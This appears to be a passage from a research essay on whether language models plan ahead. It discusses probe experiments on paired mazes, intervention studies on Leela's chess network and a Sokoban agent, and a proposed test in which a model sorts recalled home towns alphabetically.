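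The probe scored 0.020 on 293 pairs of mazes. A simple classifier that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no hidden states, scored 0.195. Sion investigated the failure and found that the probe could not identify even places that the prompt named right next to the chosen move. The probe represented each place by the embeddings of its label, without the context in which the model had read it. Its low score therefore does not show that the model had no information about the path it rejected.

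A new probe using representations taken from the prompt succeeded on about 0.69 of the pairs. This didn't show much either, because each maze had only two places at the second step, one on each branch. A probe that recognised the place on the chosen branch could find the other by elimination, and a probe designed to do that scored 0.818. An even earlier version of the task asked for the last place on the rejected branch, which always had the lowest reward in the prompt, so finding the smallest number was enough to identify it.

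### Paired mazes

Sion then redesigned the mazes to rule out elimination. The rejected branch now forked into two paths of equal length, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Exchanging the labels in two lines of the prompt swapped these paths but didn't change the better move. Those lines came after the two candidate places. Since a language model reads from left to right, its hidden states for the candidates were identical in both mazes, which Sion confirmed.

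Call the two candidates $B$ and $C$, and suppose that $B$ leads to the reward in the first maze and $C$ in the second. A decoder that sees only the model's choice and the candidates' hidden states gets the same input both times. If it names $B$ with probability $q$, its expected accuracy over the two mazes is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A decoder that uses only what is the same across the mazes can't exceed an accuracy of one half. Higher accuracy must come from something that differs between them, such as the hidden state just before the answer. But the prompts also differ, so even a successful probe wouldn't show that the model had followed the path. The model might have worked backwards from the reward, or merely encoded the changed lines.

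The probe was right in 52.1% of the mazes, which isn't reliably above 50% (p = 0.18). This time it had passed two sensitivity checks. It identified the first place on the chosen branch among twelve candidates with 88.6% accuracy, and it identified which path on the chosen branch continued with 75.6% accuracy. In an earlier run the probe was right in 47.9% of the mazes, but it had failed the first check, so Sion treated that result as inconclusive.

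The later result doesn't prove the information was absent. Sion tested one type of probe at a single token position, in a layer selected because it was good for reading the chosen branch. The model could have held information about the rejected branch elsewhere, or used it earlier and then dropped it, since it only had to write one letter. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so a small effect is possible. Sion decided against a larger confirmatory test because, with 600 groups of mazes, it would have had only about a 35 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of two percentage points.

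When the changed lines came before the candidates in the prompt, accuracy rose to 0.703. But the candidates' hidden states could then differ between the mazes, so the bound no longer applied. Sion never ran the planned test of whether such information influences the model's choice.

The pairs also caused a statistical problem. Sion had planned to count how often the probe was right in both mazes, assuming that an uninformed probe would do so a quarter of the time. But a probe that always gives opposite answers in the two mazes will be right in both half the time, even if it has no information about which answer belongs to which maze. In simulations with such a probe, the planned test gave a false positive every time, so Sion replaced it before collecting the data.

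### Networks that do look ahead

A test that finds no planning is weak evidence that a system doesn't plan, unless the test can detect planning where it exists. Sion's checks showed that the probe could read the chosen branch, but not that it could detect planning. Researchers could check this by first trying their methods on networks in which interventions have already shown look-ahead, such as Leela's chess network and the Sokoban agent.

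Jenner and colleagues showed that Leela often fails to choose the right first move when a patch alters the square where the player's second move would land. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4, so h4 is the square to patch. They took the replacement from an altered position that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network's, so that the patch targeted something only the stronger network detects.

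As a control, the researchers took, in each puzzle, the most influential of the 61 squares that had no special role. On average, patching it would have reduced a 50 per cent probability for the right first move to about 37 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the landing square.

A more specific intervention targeted attention heads that follow the moves of one type of piece. In the rook heads, the researchers cut the flow of information out of h4, except to the square the rook came from. The network could then still process the rook's move to h4 but had trouble computing what the rook would do there. In 60 per cent of puzzles, cutting the flow in the heads for the relevant piece had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. Cutting it in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

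These puzzles favour look-ahead, because the researchers kept only those that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't. Sandmann and colleagues found that the same mechanism can also be at work in puzzles where the network finally chooses a different move. Researchers should therefore measure how an intervention changes probabilities, not only whether it changes the answer.

Bush and colleagues replaced a Sokoban agent's plan with another specific plan. The agent has a hidden state for each square of the board, and probes could read from it which way the agent would next enter that square and which way it would push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so their accuracy didn't come simply from working out the solution from the board.

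The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and added its direction for entering the long route to that route's first square. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. The table compares these interventions with adding random directions of about the same size.

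| Layer | Agent walks the long way | Random directions | Agent pushes a box the long way | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The researchers repeated the "never" signal at every step, so they may have partly blocked the short route from one move to the next. But in their examples, the probes also showed a new plan along the long route. The agent's plans became more accurate when it had to wait five steps before moving. During training, this extra time began to help it solve more levels at about the stage when its plans became readable.

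Both networks have a hidden state for each square, so the researchers could guess where a plan would be. Language models rarely have such an obvious place to look. Couplets are an exception, because the line break is a natural place to patch. A test on a language model therefore also needs its own controls.

### Three home towns

Suppose researchers teach a model that Oskar comes from Tolven, Mira from Brantry and Lena from Hesk. The people and towns are invented, so the model can't have read about them before, and no training text mentions two of the people together. The researchers then name Oskar, Mira and Lena in that order and ask the model for their home towns, without letting it write out any reasoning.

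| Order requested | Correct answer | Towns needed before the first word |
|---|---|---|
| As named | Tolven, Brantry, Hesk | One |
| Alphabetical by person | Hesk, Brantry, Tolven | One |
| Alphabetical by town | Brantry, Hesk, Tolven | Three |

The model can begin with "Tolven" by recalling only where Oskar comes from, then recall the other towns when it gets to them. To begin with "Brantry" for the right reason, it has to recall all three towns and compare them, because any of them could have come first. The first word matters most, as the first step does in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star graphs, where each later step is easy given the correct steps before it.

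Sorting by person is a control. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that language models address facts in a prompt by their order of mention. If they do something similar with the people in this question, answering in the order named will be easy for a reason unrelated to the number of facts required. Like sorting by town, sorting by person departs from the order of mention, but the model needs only Lena's town to begin. If the model can sort by person but not by town, the extra facts needed to sort by town are a likely reason. The researchers should also check that the model can sort the towns when the prompt states them.

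If the model recalls each town 95 per cent of the time and its failures are independent, it knows all three towns in

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

of cases. About 86 per cent is thus the ceiling for complete lists in any order, apart from lucky guesses. A model that picks one of the three towns at random will get the first word right one time in three.

The first word alone can be right more often than 86 per cent, because a model that has forgotten Hesk can still correctly begin with "Brantry". To avoid this complication, the researchers could score only groups of people whose towns the model can name when asked about each person separately. A model that guesses would then score 33 per cent, one that compares only two of the towns 67 per cent, and one that compares all three 100 per cent. But 67 per cent could also come from a model that compares all three towns half the time and otherwise guesses:

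$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.67.$$

A real experiment would need many groups of three people, because each group gives only one answer. With 300 people there are about 4.5 million possible groups, and the model could practise the task on people who don't appear in the test. A town called Addle will nearly always come first, so a model that recalls only Addle will usually be right to begin with it. Most test questions should therefore use towns that come first in some groups and second or third in others.

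### Changing one town

To find out whether the model uses all three towns, the researchers could train a second copy in the same way, except that Lena now comes from Addle. Both copies get the same prompt, but the correct alphabetical list for the second begins with "Addle" instead of "Brantry". By Sion's argument, any method that ignores Lena's town gives the same first word both times, so it can be right at most once.

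They could do something similar within a single model by replacing the hidden state at Lena's name with one from a prompt about somebody from Addle. That prompt wouldn't mention Oskar or Mira, so the copied state couldn't contain the result of the comparison. If the model then began with "Addle", it must have compared Lena's new town with the others, or used some shortcut such as picking towns that begin with A. Testing towns from the middle of the alphabet would help distinguish these explanations.

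Some changes should make no difference to the first word. If Lena's home town is changed to Norvik, the alphabetical list still begins with "Brantry". Changing Lena's job, or the home town of somebody who isn't in the question, shouldn't affect the list at all. If the list does change, the intervention has probably disrupted the model more generally.

A model trained on alphabetical lists may have learned a routine that works only for them. The researchers could introduce a new rule, such as sorting the towns by their last letter, which gives Hesk, Tolven, Brantry. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) included tests of sorting alone, in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. Its prompts supplied the words, so the model didn't have to recall anything. Language models process tokens rather than letters, so failure on the new rule would be informative only if the model could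 sort towns listed in the prompt by the same rule.

### What the three views predict

All three views predict good results when the model lists the towns in the order named. They disagree about the harder versions.

| Test | Composition requires a plan | Pattern completion is enough | Planning comes in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by town, new groups | First word close to the ceiling | First word right about one time in three | In between, and worse with more people |
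| Lena's town becomes Addle | List begins with "Addle" | First word stays the same | "Addle" becomes more likely, but not always first |
| Sorting by a new rule | Little loss | Back to one in three | Some loss, and less in stronger models |

These are strong versions of the views, and their defenders could respond to an unfavourable result by adopting weaker ones. The table is therefore useful only if they accept its predictions before the test. Anyone who thinks planning comes in degrees would have to say how much worse the model should get with each extra person.

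Failure on this test would count against the view that coherence requires a plan. A model might write, "In alphabetical order, they come from Tolven, Brantry and Hesk." The sentence is fluent and names the right towns, but the order is wrong. If a model regularly wrote such sentences, it would be producing coherent text without combining the facts it needed. These errors would not refute the claim that correct answers require early composition, but that claim is hardly controversial for this task, since nobody can reliably name the first of three towns alphabetically without knowing all three.

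Success would also need interpretation, because Noroozizadeh and colleagues showed that training can replace a long chain of lookups with one comparison. A model might similarly learn to store its towns in roughly alphabetical order, then find the first of three without sorting them step by step. It would still have to combine facts about three people before writing.

### The closest existing experiment

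Nobody seems to have published this exact test. An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) comes closest. In it, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small transformers on biographies of 100,000 invented people, including their birth dates and university subjects. They gave each of the 100 subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score, then asked the models which of two people had studied the luckier subject or been born later in the year. They trained the models on questions about 50,000 of the people and tested them on questions about the others.

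| Comparison | Constant guess | Answering at once | Writing out both facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth month | 54% | 86% | 99% |
| Subject | 51% | 54% | 99.6% |

The models could name about 98 per cent of the subjects, so they should have known both subjects in about 96 per cent of cases (0.98²). Forgotten facts can't explain the 54 per cent. With only 2,500 people to practise on, the models did no better than guessing on birth months either. Their gradual improvement on that task suggests that models can learn this kind of comparison, but need far more examples than the rule seems to require.

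Allen-Zhu and Li also asked models for two facts about the same person. If the biographies always mentioned a company before its city, the models answered well when asked for the company first, but much worse when asked for the city first. Shuffling the sentences in the biographies removed most of the difficulty. Researchers running the home-town test would have to vary their training text in the same way, or the model might fail because of how it learned the facts. Fine-tuning on invented facts carries a similar risk, as the experiments on two-hop questions show.

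GPT-4 had trouble with comparisons too. It correctly stated the birth dates of the celebrities in the test 99 per cent of the time. But when it had to say at once which of two was born first, it was right 71 per cent of the time for births between 1900 and 1950, and only 52 per cent for births between 1900 and 1910. These results are from 2023, and current models may do much better. The study also compared only two people at a time and didn't alter a stored fact to see whether the answer changed.

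### From early composition to a plan

Even a perfect score on the home-town test wouldn't show that the model had planned its list, because it may work out each town only when it is about to write it. To start the list with "Brantry", the model needs the same facts and the same comparison as it would to say which of the three towns comes first in the alphabet, and that one-town answer has no later towns to plan. It may then compare the remaining towns again after each one it writes.

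To test for a stored order, the researchers could search the hidden states at the end of the prompt for information about which town comes second and which comes third, then swap the two. A model that follows a stored order would then write "Brantry, Tolven, Hesk", whereas one that chooses each town as it writes would still produce the correct list.

The published definitions of planning also require the later word to shape the words before it. Suppose the model has learned that Tolven is an island, and researchers ask it to announce where the alphabetical list will end. It might write, "The list ends on an island: Brantry, Hesk, Tolven." The researchers could then replace the model's representation of Tolven with that of Tarsin, a mountain village that would also come last. If the model then wrote "in the mountains" and ended the list with "Tarsin", its representation of the last town would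 have shaped the phrase before the list.
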